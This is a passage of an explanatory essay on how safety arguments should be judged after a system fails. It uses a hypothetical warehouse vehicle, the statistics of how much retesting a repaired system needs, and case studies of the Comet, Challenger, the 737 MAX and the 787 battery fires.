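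Finally, the assessor writes what Bloomfield and Rushby call a sentencing statement, which gives a judgement on the system and the reasons for trusting that judgement. The assessor may also conclude that the safety case is insufficient to judge either way. This is often the right conclusion when the only evidence for an added assumption is the failure it explains.

### The three additions compared

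| Step | A: the miss was a one-off | B: the claim excludes low sun | C: glare blinds the camera and a filter prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Old argument | The claim covers any hour and needs a camera that works in all the site's lighting | Same | Same |
| 2. Changes | A note about the miss | An exception to the claim | A brightness limit for the camera, and a filter |
| 3. Type of response | A probability revision of zero | A scope restriction | An identified cause and a change to the system |
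| 4. Newly forbidden | Nothing | Nothing about detection; movement in low sun, if the vehicle is programmed to stop | An unfiltered camera that works above the limit; a filtered camera that glare blinds |
| 5. Evidence | Used: the miss. Later: none | Used: the miss and the time of day. Later: none | Used: the miss and any images or light readings from that afternoon. Later: the lamp tests, once somebody runs them |
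| 6. Refuting result | A miss in 50 repeat runs in the same light | Misses above 1 in 1,000 when the sun is not low | A miss in 50 runs in dim light with the filter fitted, or a contrary result in either lamp test |
| 7. Other claims affected | The 99 per cent confidence, which came from a log without misses | Any plan that needs the vehicle at all hours | Lane-following and pallet detection; the whole test log, which came from a vehicle without a filter |
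| 8. Main counterargument | The same light will cause the same miss, and nobody has checked | Headlights may blind the camera at night | The software cannot recognise people with light behind them, and the filter makes this worse |

Addition A gives the reviewer almost nothing to examine, so the reasonable response is to ask for the repeat runs. Reviewers can't judge addition B until the manufacturer says how low "low" is. Only addition C is ready for testing, but it creates the most work because it casts doubt on other claims and on the original log. A manufacturer that wants a quick approval therefore has a reason to prefer A. Reviewers should be careful not to favor A for its shorter list of consequences, which is short because A explains so little.

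### Is there evidence that any of this works?

A fair objection is that the procedure borrows from methods whose value is uncertain. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, write in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* that "Empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak." They add that this doesn't mean safety cases are worthless, and that researchers haven't shown that most other safety activities are effective either. But companies could spend the money that goes to safety cases on alternatives such as following detailed technical standards, and critics argue that safety cases may encourage confirmation bias.

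The main evaluation that Habli and colleagues found was a 2017 study by Rinehart and others, which drew on published literature and interviews with practitioners. It identified seven claimed benefits of safety cases, such as organising information better than conventional methods do. However, the literature included very little systematic testing, and the interviews recorded what practitioners thought of their own methods. Habli and colleagues consider reports from large projects that used safety cases to be little more than detailed anecdotes. In 2020 Graydon turned the claims into testable hypotheses of the form "this type of argument gives this person more of this benefit than that alternative". Habli and colleagues consider this progress but object that the hypotheses leave out the type of system and the setting, both of which could change the result.

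They outline their own study of aircraft software, which would compare a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents produced under an aviation software standard. Researchers would measure engineers' understanding of how software failures contribute to hazards, then count safety events over five years. One plausible hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference for ordinary wheel brakes but reduces safety events for an aircraft that taxis by itself. They admit that the study would be expensive and that few companies would pay to do the same safety work twice. They think observational case studies are more feasible.

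Little has changed with Hawkins's later method. He uses a simplified insulin pump as the example and leaves validation to future work. By the standard he had set earlier with Habli and Alexander, an example that only illustrates a method can help explain it but has no external validity.

This uncertainty matters more to a regulator deciding whether to require safety cases than to a reviewer who already has one to assess. The reviewer has to accept or reject addition C, either by following an explicit procedure or through an unstructured reading. No direct evidence shows that the eight steps would do better, but this would be easier to study than the effect of safety cases on accidents. Researchers could collect old revisions to safety cases for which later events showed whether the explanation was right. They could give these to two groups of engineers, have only one group use the procedure,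 and compare how often each group accepted an explanation that later failed. The engineers would have to be unfamiliar with the cases, which rules out the famous accidents.

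## How much new evidence does a repaired system need?

Suppose addition C passes all its tests, so the manufacturer has a good explanation of the miss and a repair. But the manufacturer's main claim is a rate of at most 1 miss in 1,000, and the 4,603 clean tests behind that claim were run on a vehicle without a filter. The regulator has to decide how many more tests to ask for and whether the old ones still count.

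### Where the number 4,603 comes from

If a vehicle misses each person with probability p, independently of the others, it has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n tests without a miss. Even a vehicle exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 will often get through 1,000 tests, so 1,000 clean tests are poor evidence. To claim the limit with confidence c, the testers need a run so long that a vehicle at the limit would complete it with a probability of only 1 − c:

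> (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c
> n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and c = 99 per cent, n rounds up to 4,603 tests. Accepting 95 per cent confidence would still require 2,995. The claimed failure rate has a much larger effect on n, since a claim of 1 in 10,000 at 99 per cent confidence takes about 46,000 tests.

"99 per cent confidence" means that a vehicle with a higher miss rate than claimed would have failed the test at least 99 times in 100. It is not the probability that the vehicle meets the claim. To calculate that probability, a Bayesian needs a prior distribution over miss rates. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, reaching a probability of 99 per cent takes almost the same number of tests, 4,602 (Littlewood and Wright, 1997, *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*).

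### Starting again or counting the miss

Littlewood and Wright took up the problem because of a nuclear reactor whose operator had offered to test its shutdown software on 5,000 simulated emergencies. The people involved asked what should happen if the software failed in one of them. Everyone agreed that the operator would have to remove the fault, but they still had to decide how long the next test should be.

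One answer is to treat the repaired system as new. The warehouse vehicle would then need 4,603 fresh tests, and its old log would not count as evidence. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, describe this as the practice for nuclear protection software, which engineers correct and retest from scratch after any failure.

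The other answer is to pool the old and new tests and count the miss. The total then has to be large enough that a vehicle at the limit would probably have missed more than one person:

> (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − c

The first term is the chance of no misses and the second is the chance of exactly one. The smallest n that works is 6,636. The manufacturer already has 4,603 clean tests and one miss, so it needs 2,032 more tests, all of them clean.

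Pooling saves the manufacturer more than half the testing, but it relies on another added assumption, that the repair made nothing worse. By themselves, the 2,032 clean tests support the claim with only 87 per cent confidence. The rest of the confidence comes from the old log, which is evidence about the repaired vehicle only if that vehicle is at least as good as the old one. This isn't obvious, because the filter darkens every image and 50 runs in a dim aisle are too few to rule out a modest rise in the miss rate.

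Littlewood and Wright show that starting again can be more lenient than pooling, because although it gives the manufacturer no credit for past success, it also discards the failure. If a vehicle fails on its 300th test, pooling requires 6,336 more tests, while starting again requires only 4,603. The two methods require the same number of further tests when the failure comes at about test 2,033. An early failure suggests that the system or its developers are poor, or that the problem is harder than the developers thought, and fixing one fault changes none of this.

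A manufacturer that is allowed to restart the test as often as it likes will eventually pass, even if it never repairs anything. A vehicle just over the limit has about a 1 per cent chance of passing each time, so it has an even chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts.

### Two stopping rules

Littlewood and Wright propose setting the length of each new test from the whole record so far. Their first rule extends the pooled calculation to any number of failures. They then criticise this rule because being 99 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1 per cent chance that it is higher, possibly much higher. People who work near the machine want to know how likely the machine is to get through the next month without missing anyone.

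So the second rule sets a target for that probability instead. Write N for the total number of tests, k for the number of failures among them and m for the number of people the vehicle will meet next. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, the chance that it misses none of the m people is approximately

> (N / (N + m))ᵏ⁺¹

Each failure multiplies the chance by another N / (N + m), so N has to grow roughly in proportion to k + 1. The table gives the totals under both rules, with m = 46 chosen so that both rules start from the same total.

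| Failures so far | Total tests for 99% probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Total tests for a 99% chance of no miss among the next 46 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 46,239 |

Under the first rule, later failures add fewer tests than earlier ones. The first failure adds 2,033 tests to the total and the ninth adds 1,381. Under the second rule, every failure adds about 4,627, so the next run of tests is always longer than the original run, however late the failure came. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule for this reason. Under that rule, the warehouse vehicle would need 4,625 more tests without a failure, slightly more than if it were new.

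Both rules assume that the failure rate stays the same. Littlewood and Wright give no credit for the repair because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to that rate. The little evidence they had suggested that the contributions of individual software faults vary by several orders of magnitude and can be tiny. They admit that the model ignores the possibility that a repair introduces a new and worse fault, and say that the model is therefore not conservative enough.

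The amount of testing required also depends on the starting assumption that all failure rates are equally likely. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) replace this assumption with a few probabilities that an assessor could defend, and look for the least favourable prior consistent with them. In one of their examples, the test needed to support a claim about the next 46 demands grows from 4,602 to 46,861 demands, even without a failure.

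After a failure, there can be cases in which no amount of clean running is enough. Suppose that, beforehand, the assessor could say only how likely the miss rate was to fall in each of three bands: below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 2,000, or higher. On the least favourable reading, the lowest band means a rate of zero, which the miss has ruled out, and the middle band means a rate of 1 in 2,000. A vehicle with that rate has a 98 per cent chance of getting past the next 46 people without a miss, so even an endless clean log could not guarantee a 99 per cent chance. The assessor would need better reasons to trust the design, rather than more test runs.

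A failure can also remove one of the main grounds for confidence in software, the possibility that it has no faults at all. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, gives the chance of surviving n demands as

> P(no faults) + P(faults) × (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the chance that faulty software fails on a given demand. If the first term is 0.9, the total never drops below 0.9, however large n gets. One failure due to the software reduces that term to zero. To restore it for the repaired version, its developers have to argue that they have removed the last fault, which is a much bigger claim than that they have removed this one.

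### Whether the tests resemble real use

All these numbers apply only if each type of situation comes up as often in the tests as in real use. If the original 4,603 tests took place at midday, another 4,603 at midday would still not test the system in low sun.

Bishop and Povyakalo work out what a mismatch costs. Divide the situations into classes, and let pᵢ be the share of real use in class i and nᵢ the number of clean tests in it. With confidence c, the failure probability is at most about

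> ln(1 / (1 − c)) × the largest value of pᵢ / nᵢ

Suppose that 5 per cent of the people who step out in the warehouse do so in low sun, but the testers ran only 1 per cent of their tests, 46 in all, in that light. Those 46 clean tests can't rule out a miss rate of about 10 per cent in low sun. The overall miss rate could then be 10 per cent of 5 per cent, or 5 in 1,000, which is five times the limit. If the testers ran no tests in low sun, the vehicle might miss everyone who steps out then, and the overall rate could exceed 1 in 20.

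Only 184 more tests in low sun would make the test set match conditions in the warehouse closely enough to bring the bound back to about 1 in 1,000. The regulator would probably learn more from these than from thousands of further tests at midday.

Tests may also depend on one another. Fifty runs on one sunny afternoon all take place in similar light, so they provide less evidence than fifty runs on different days. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) account for an assessor's doubts about independence when deriving bounds for systems that have not failed in testing.

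### Carrying evidence over from the old version

Developers of self-driving cars can't repeat all their tests after a repair, as a warehouse manufacturer can with 4,603 tests. Human drivers in the United States are involved in about one fatal event per 100 million miles. By the formula above, a self-driving car would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to support the same rate with 95 per cent confidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) call such distances infeasible, and developers who restarted the count after every software update would never reach them.

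The alternative is to use what the developers knew before the test. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the worst prior consistent with them. The assessor might be 90 per cent confident that the car meets a goal a hundred times stricter than the human rate. In the worst case, the remaining 10 per cent of the probability lies just above the human rate, where clean miles take longest to rule it out. Even then, 75.5 million miles are enough. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) give this figure in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, where they also ask how much the record of an earlier version should count as evidence.

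The international standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako and colleagues consider this too strict. Small changes can ruin a system but seldom do, so the old version's record is still relevant, though somewhat less so. They ask the assessor to state a confidence, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. After a bug fix, φ depends on how often similar fixes to similar systems have reduced reliability. Salako and colleagues warn assessors not to express this confidence in whichever form gives the most favourable result.

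By their mathematics, past a certain point, more clean miles by the old version lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that the new version is no worse leaves a 5 per cent chance that it is worse, without saying how safe the old version would be in that case. That 5 per cent could lie entirely in the cases where the old version was extremely safe, and every clean mile makes those cases more likely.

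Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid this with a stronger assumption, that φ is the same however good the old version was. It suits changes such as adding an independent safety monitor. If the old version has a practically unlimited clean record, the guaranteed odds that the new one meets the limit p after n clean tests of its own are

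> φ / (1 − φ) × ((1 − ε) / (1 − p))ⁿ

where ε is a stricter goal that the developers had some chance of achieving. Without new tests, n is zero and the confidence is simply φ. Thus no quantity of old evidence can make anyone more confident in the new version than they are that the change did no harm. If p is 1 in 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10,000, reaching 99 per cent takes 2,663 new tests when φ is 0.9, and 3,883 when φ is 0.75.

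The manufacturer can't simply put its own numbers into the formula, because the formula assumes that the old version never failed, and the warehouse vehicle has had a failure. Littlewood and Wright allow for failures but not for harmful repairs, and the vehicle's repair may have been harmful.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a cruder bound that does cover this position. If the old system's failure probability is known to be a, and φ is the confidence that the repair did no harm, the new system's expected failure probability is at most 1 − (1 − a)φ. With a at 1 in 1,000 and φ at 0.99, this is about 11 in 1,000, eleven times the old rate. The bound is so high because nothing limits the damage in the 1 per cent of cases where the repair did harm, so the repaired vehicle might then fail to detect anyone.

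A weaker backup claim limits the initial risk if the main claim is wrong, as Strigini (2025) points out in workshop slides. If the manufacturer could establish that even a botched repair leaves the vehicle missing at most 1 person in 50, the bound would fall from 11 in 1,000 to about 1.2 in 1,000. The manufacturer would need only 228 clean tests to support that claim with 99 per cent confidence. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, similarly aim for moderate confidence before a vehicle is used extensively, and build on it as safe operation accumulates.

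Littlewood and colleagues also warn against reusing the prior that suited the old system for its replacement. This is optimistic even if the replacement is certain to be better, because the improvement may turn very unreliable systems, which a few tests would expose, into slightly substandard ones, which can pass thousands of tests.

### When one repair follows another

The vehicle may keep missing people after the filter, and the manufacturer may explain and repair each miss in turn. Lakatos would call this series of repairs degenerating if each one only explained the last miss and never successfully predicted anything new.

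Lakatos didn't claim that scientists must abandon a degenerating programme, because some recover. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, didn't fit, and for decades Prout's supporters blamed impure samples. In the twentieth century physicists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. The supporters had been more or less right to persist, although their explanation was wrong.

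Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected that this makes the standard useless. Without a time limit, the standard rules nothing out because a defender can always ask for more time, but any limit would be arbitrary because the programme might recover the day after it expired. Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos was an anarchist in disguise. Lakatos replied that scientists may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record, but that journals may refuse to publish their papers and foundations may refuse to fund them.

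This reply separates what someone may believe from what others must support, which is easier to defend in safety than in science. A regulator who withdraws the vehicle doesn't have to claim that the design is hopeless. The manufacturer can keep improving it in a fenced-off aisle, with dummies, for as long as its money lasts. The regulator decides only whether people should walk in front of it in the meantime. Feyerabend asked why not wait a little longer, and in safety the reason is that somebody may get hurt.

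There is no logical reason to set the limit at the third miss rather than the fourth, just as there is none for choosing exactly 1 in 1,000 or 99 per cent. British drivers usually lose their licence at 12 penalty points, though their driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly that total. A limit like this works because everyone knows it beforehand, so nobody can move it to suit the latest case.

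A more serious difficulty is that a strict limit will lead to more injuries if the forklift trucks that replace a withdrawn vehicle hit more people than it did. The regulator therefore needs to compare the vehicle with whatever would replace it. A limit on the number of misses also gives the manufacturer a reason to classify the next miss as something else, so the definition of a miss has to be fixed at the same time as the limit.

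The stopping rules offer a limit without a date. Since the required total rises with every failure, a system that keeps failing often enough never qualifies, and Littlewood and Wright accept that the process may not end. However, their rules take no account of whether anyone understood the failures. For that, the regulator needs a record of the repairs, such as this invented one:

| Miss | Clean encounters since the last miss | Explanation and repair | Prediction agreed before testing | Result |
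|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,603 | Glare; fit a filter | An unfiltered camera fails under a bright lamp | Held |
| 2 | 1,900 | Dust on the lens; clean it daily | The vehicle misses a dummy when the lens is dusty | Failed |
| 3 | 1,200 | A one-off; no repair | None | None |
| 4 | 700 | The filter is too dark for the evening shift; add lamps | In dim light, the vehicle misses more dummies with the filter than without | Held |

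The most direct measure is the share of additions whose predictions held, which is two out of four. The one-off should be included in the four, since otherwise a manufacturer could improve its score by predicting nothing. A prediction should count only if it would probably have failed had the explanation been wrong, which rules out "The filter will make the image darker" because that would hold every time.

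The length of the clean runs is a second measure, and here the runs get shorter after every repair. If the repairs had made no difference, four runs would come in descending order only 1 time in 24. This decline isn't visible in the pooled log, which contains 4 misses in 8,407 encounters, or about 1 in 2,100. That rate looks comfortably within the limit, although the latest run ended after 700 encounters. The vehicle would need another 3,193 clean tests under Littlewood and Wright's first rule, or another 14,700 under their second, but both figures assume a constant miss rate, which this record gives some reason to doubt.

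The regulator can also count how many changes did harm. The filter seems to have caused the fourth miss, so one of the four responses made something worse, which suggests a φ of about 0.75 for the next repair. In the earlier example, even a version with no recorded failures would then need 3,883 new tests, not far short of the 4,603 needed for an untested vehicle.

Four repairs are too few to estimate precisely how often a manufacturer's predictions hold. If two of the four predictions held, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run share that hold would run from 7 to 93 per cent. A regulator could learn more by pooling the records of many products and manufacturers, provided that all the manufacturers wrote down their predictions beforehand.

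## What do accident inquiries show about earlier explanations of failure?

Few regulators have pooled records of repairs and predictions, so accident inquiries are the nearest substitute. When a machine fails a second time, investigators can usually demand the letters, minutes and test results from the months in between to establish how people explained the first failure and what they did about it. The four cases here come from aviation and spaceflight.

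### The Comet's return to service

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service in May 1952. It cruised at about twice the height of other airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a pressure difference about 50 per cent greater than usual. On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba while climbing out of Rome, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet passenger services at once. A committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which advised the minister on whether aircraft were fit to fly, then considered what to modify.

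The *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955) lists six possible causes that the committee considered: vibrating control surfaces, abnormal loads from gusts, faulty flying controls, metal fatigue, a burst cabin and an engine fire. The committee thought fire was the most likely. Engineers made many modifications, including putting steel plate around the turbines in case a blade broke, although no blade in this type of engine ever had. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes these as modifications to the suspected origins of a "yet-unknown failure".

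Metal fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loading, such as the pressure changes on an airliner's cabin each time it climbs and descends. The committee worried about fatigue in the wing but not in the cabin, because de Havilland had tested the cabin. In 1953 the company had tested a front section for about 18,000 pressure cycles before it cracked at the corner of a window. De Havilland expected an aircraft to make about 10,000 pressurised flights in its life, and G-ALYP had made only 1,290.

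Nobody claimed to have found the cause. The Air Registration Board's chairman, Lord Brabazon, wrote that the modifications would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, another advisory body, admitted that the Elba crash might share an unknown cause with a 1953 Comet crash near Calcutta, which an Indian court had attributed to a storm. It still saw no justification for special restrictions. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet, G-ALYY, crashed near Naples after leaving Rome, killing all 21 people on board. It had reached about the same height as G-ALYP after about the same time in the air.

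The Comet returned to service on the assumption that the committee's list of possible causes included the real one. Rushby's engineer similarly assumed that an aircraft has no fourth mode of flight. If the Comet assumption was right, no more Comets would break up, but the only way to test this was to fly passengers.

The committee's preferred explanation, fire, was easier to test. The Royal Navy was already raising wreckage, and the four engines reached de Havilland's engine company on 21 March, two days before flights resumed. Engineers examined them and found no sign that any engine had failed before the aircraft broke up. Other wreckage showed that the fire started only after the cabin burst. If flights had been delayed by a few weeks, investigators might therefore have ruled out fire as the cause before they resumed. In fairness to the committee, the salvage crews eventually recovered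 far more wreckage than anyone had expected in March.

### What the water tank showed

After the Naples crash, the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government laboratory at Farnborough, took over the investigation. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report says the RAE turned to fatigue in the cabin mainly because the crashes had happened in similar circumstances and because the modifications made after the first seemed to rule out many of the other causes. The modifications provided this evidence only because a second aircraft crashed.

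The RAE put a third Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank, filled both the cabin and the tank with water, and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate flights. If the cabin had burst while full of air, the explosion would have equalled that of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed most of the evidence. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of another 1,830 flights, the cabin split, starting at the corner of a window.

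This total of 3,060 was far below the 18,000 cycles of the 1953 test, but well above the 1,290 and 900 flights of the aircraft that crashed. The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, Mr Tye, thought it improbable that two aircraft would fail so early if 3,060 was a typical life. The RAE replied that the fatigue lives of nominally identical structures vary by a factor of at least nine when the stress is high, while the lives of these three Comets differed by a factor of just over three. The factor of nine was another auxiliary assumption, but the RAE took it from experience with other structures rather than choosing it to fit the Comets.

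The investigators also predicted that if the cabin had burst in the air, large pieces would have landed some distance from the main wreckage. The RAE therefore asked for a search of the seabed along the flight path, back towards Rome. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof with two small windows for radio aerials. Experts found signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole at the corner of one window, and the court concluded that the break had probably started there. The investigators had thus used the burst-cabin explanation to work out where to look for something nobody had yet found, as astronomers had used the Neptune hypothesis.

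The court also had to explain why the 1953 test had been misleading. Before that test, de Havilland had pressurised the same cabin section to twice its working pressure. This had probably stretched the metal permanently at the window corners, which reduced the stress there in later cycles. The section therefore lasted longer than the cabin of an aircraft in service would have. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew this was possible but thought 18,000 cycles was more than enough to allow for it. The court considered his view reasonable "in the then state of knowledge".

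The cause of the Naples crash remained less certain. Nobody could salvage the wreckage, so the court gave no definite answer, as the minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1955). The RAE said only that the explanation for the Elba crash appeared to apply to Naples too.

### Challenger's seals

The Comet's engineers had one unexplained loss to deal with, whereas NASA's had years of warnings about the space shuttle's booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between booster segments against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but after several flights engineers found that gas had eroded them.

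NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, kept the shuttle flying based on two assumptions. They assumed that the O-ring erosion had a safety margin, because it was much shallower than the depth at which a ring would fail. They also assumed that the secondary ring would hold if the primary ring failed.

NASA's own classification contradicted the assumption about the secondary ring. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA had rated the O-rings "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that they had no backup and their failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985 engineers found erosion on a secondary ring after flight 51-B, which indicated that the primary ring had failed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, then placed a constraint on further launches but regularly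 waived it. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Jesse Moore, who headed the flight readiness review, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

On the night before Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, records that company executives and Marshall managers rejected calls for a delay. The next day hot gas escaped through a joint, and Challenger broke up, killing all seven people on board.

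The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticised the safety margin in "Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle", an appendix to the commission's report. On one flight the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and in tests a ring had failed only when it was cut to a depth of one radius. NASA called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a safety factor is spare strength in something that is working as designed. If a bridge carries its normal load and a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing.

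Feynman also criticised the formula that engineers used to predict the erosion. They had fitted it to earlier measurements, some of which were twice the value it gave and some half. Its agreement with those measurements was therefore weak evidence that the next erosion would be shallow. The record of safe flights was also weak evidence, because by the formula used earlier for the warehouse vehicle, 24 flights without a loss support only a loss rate below about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

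### Did NASA's managers break the rules?

The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. It also found that NASA minimised the problem in briefings to management. According to *Power to Explore*, the commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials.

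The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to write about a case of misconduct. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a post about her book, quotes her plan to examine the rule violations the commission had identified, since her definition of misconduct required them. After most of a decade in the archives, she challenged some of the conclusions she had set out to confirm. She argued that waivers were a formal NASA procedure and that the managers who used them were largely following the rules. In her account, engineers and managers gradually got used to the erosion because each decision to accept a little more damage looked reasonable given the one before. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

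The disagreement affects what an organisation should change after such an accident. If the managers broke the rules, NASA needed to enforce them better. If Vaughan is right, enforcement would have achieved little, because a manager can follow every procedure for approving an assumption without anyone asking whether it is true. But she and the commission agree that NASA repeatedly found damage that its design did not allow for and then accepted it. An assessor can look for this sequence in the documents without deciding whether anyone behaved badly.

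### Relying on the crew of the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea. A software system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On 7 November the FAA issued a directive to operators. According to the House Transportation Committee (2019), the directive warned that the fault could cause a dive and "possible impact with terrain", and it identified existing procedures for crews to follow. The 737 MAX continued to fly with the same software.

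The safety argument now depended on an assumption about pilots. The FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could comply with the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, despite the many alarms that the Lion Air crew had faced. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports this from a hearing led by Peter DeFazio, the House committee's chair. In a risk analysis completed on 3 December, the FAA also estimated that, if nobody corrected the flaw, there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet that it expected to reach 4,800 aircraft, as FlightGlobal reported.

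The predicted number of crashes depends heavily on how often crews are assumed to fail. Suppose the fault causes a crash only when the crew fails to react in time. If 1 crew in 100 fails, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 occurrences of the fault. If 1 in 10 failed, those occurrences would cause about 150 crashes.

Engineers could have tested the assumption by giving ordinary crews the fault in a simulator without warning and timing their reactions. A simulator test before the aircraft entered service had already cast doubt on it. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The test involved only one pilot, but an airline crew was unlikely to be better prepared than a test pilot.

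On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa. This crash and the earlier Lion Air crash killed 346 people in total, and regulators grounded the model. If the Ethiopian crew was the first to face the fault after the directive, the chance of a crash was only 1 in 100 by the FAA's figure.

People still disagree about how well this crew followed the procedure. But poor flying would not justify the FAA's assumption, because the FAA had assumed that crews would react well. It would matter only if this crew was unusually bad, and that claim is a further assumption.

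The FAA's estimate also differed from most additions in predicting more crashes. Presumably the FAA expected Boeing to deliver a repair before most of the flights covered by the estimate took place. In that case, the FAA needed to justify the risk over the next few months, which a figure for the whole life of the fleet does not show.

### Containing a fire that nobody could fully explain

On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked Boeing 787 in Boston. Nine days later, a battery failed on another 787 in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent, or release hot gas, about once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events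 in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

Boeing had based the estimate on about 14,000 industrial battery cells of a similar design, none of which had failed. It had also assumed that a short circuit inside one cell would cause only that cell to vent, without a fire. The evidence for this included a test in which the battery's manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one cell and the neighbouring cells did not vent. But GS Yuasa had used an early version of the battery and had not grounded it electrically as it would be in an aircraft. In Boston, all eight cells overheated one after another.

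The NTSB determined that an internal short circuit started the fire in Boston. Japan's investigator, the JTSB, could not conclusively identify what caused the short circuit in the battery over Japan. It suspected that the cold contributed, since low temperatures can make lithium metal build up inside a cell. It also mentioned contamination during manufacture and unexpected behaviour by the charger.

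As with the Comet, the regulator allowed the aircraft to return to service before anyone had established the root cause. The FAA's directive of April 2013 required changes with three separate purposes:

- **Prevention:** better electrical insulation, a narrower voltage range and other changes made it less likely that a cell would overheat.
- **Isolation:** insulation between the cells made it less likely that one overheating cell would set off the others.
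- **Containment:** a sealed steel enclosure surrounded the battery, and a titanium duct carried heat and gas out of the aircraft.

Preventing a fire required knowing roughly why cells overheat, but containing one did not, because an enclosure can hold a burning battery whether cold, dirt or the charger started the fire. According to the journalist Negroni, the JTSB's chairman, Norihiro Goto, told reporters, "Maybe we have not found the cause but we have a workable solution."

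An incident soon tested the enclosure. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) records that on 14 January 2014 a technician in the cockpit of a 787 at Tokyo's Narita airport noticed white smoke coming from under the aircraft. Boeing said that only one of the battery's eight cells had vented, and FlightGlobal noted that this would mean the failure had not spread. According to FlightGlobal, the Japanese regulator later concluded that isolation and containment had worked as Boeing intended but prevention had not. If Boeing had tried only to make cells less likely to overheat, the new event would have left its safety case with much the same problem as before.

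One success is limited evidence. The enclosure also relies on assumptions, for example that no fire will be hotter than the steel can withstand and that the disc sealing the duct will open. It does not keep the battery working, and the JTSB asked the FAA to assess how a flight would be affected when the battery disconnects itself after a cell vents.

Engineers can't contain every kind of failure. A steel box can surround a battery, but no practical enclosure could have protected the Comet's passengers when the cabin burst. The Comet's owners could only find the cause or keep the aircraft grounded.

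### The cases compared

| | Comet | Challenger | 737 MAX | 787 batteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | Break-up near Elba, January 1954 | Eroded seals on several flights | Lion Air crash, October 2018 | Two battery failures, January 2013 |
| What people added | Modifications for every cause they could think of | A safety margin and a backup seal | Reliance on crews to recognise the fault | Prevention, isolation and containment |
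| What it predicted | No more losses from those causes | Erosion stays shallow, or the secondary ring holds | 99 in 100 crews react within 10 seconds | If a cell overheats, the rest of the aircraft is safe |
| What people checked | The modified parts, but not the cabin for fatigue | Seals after each flight; they waived the constraint that followed | The risk to the fleet on paper | The new design, in tests that the FAA observed |
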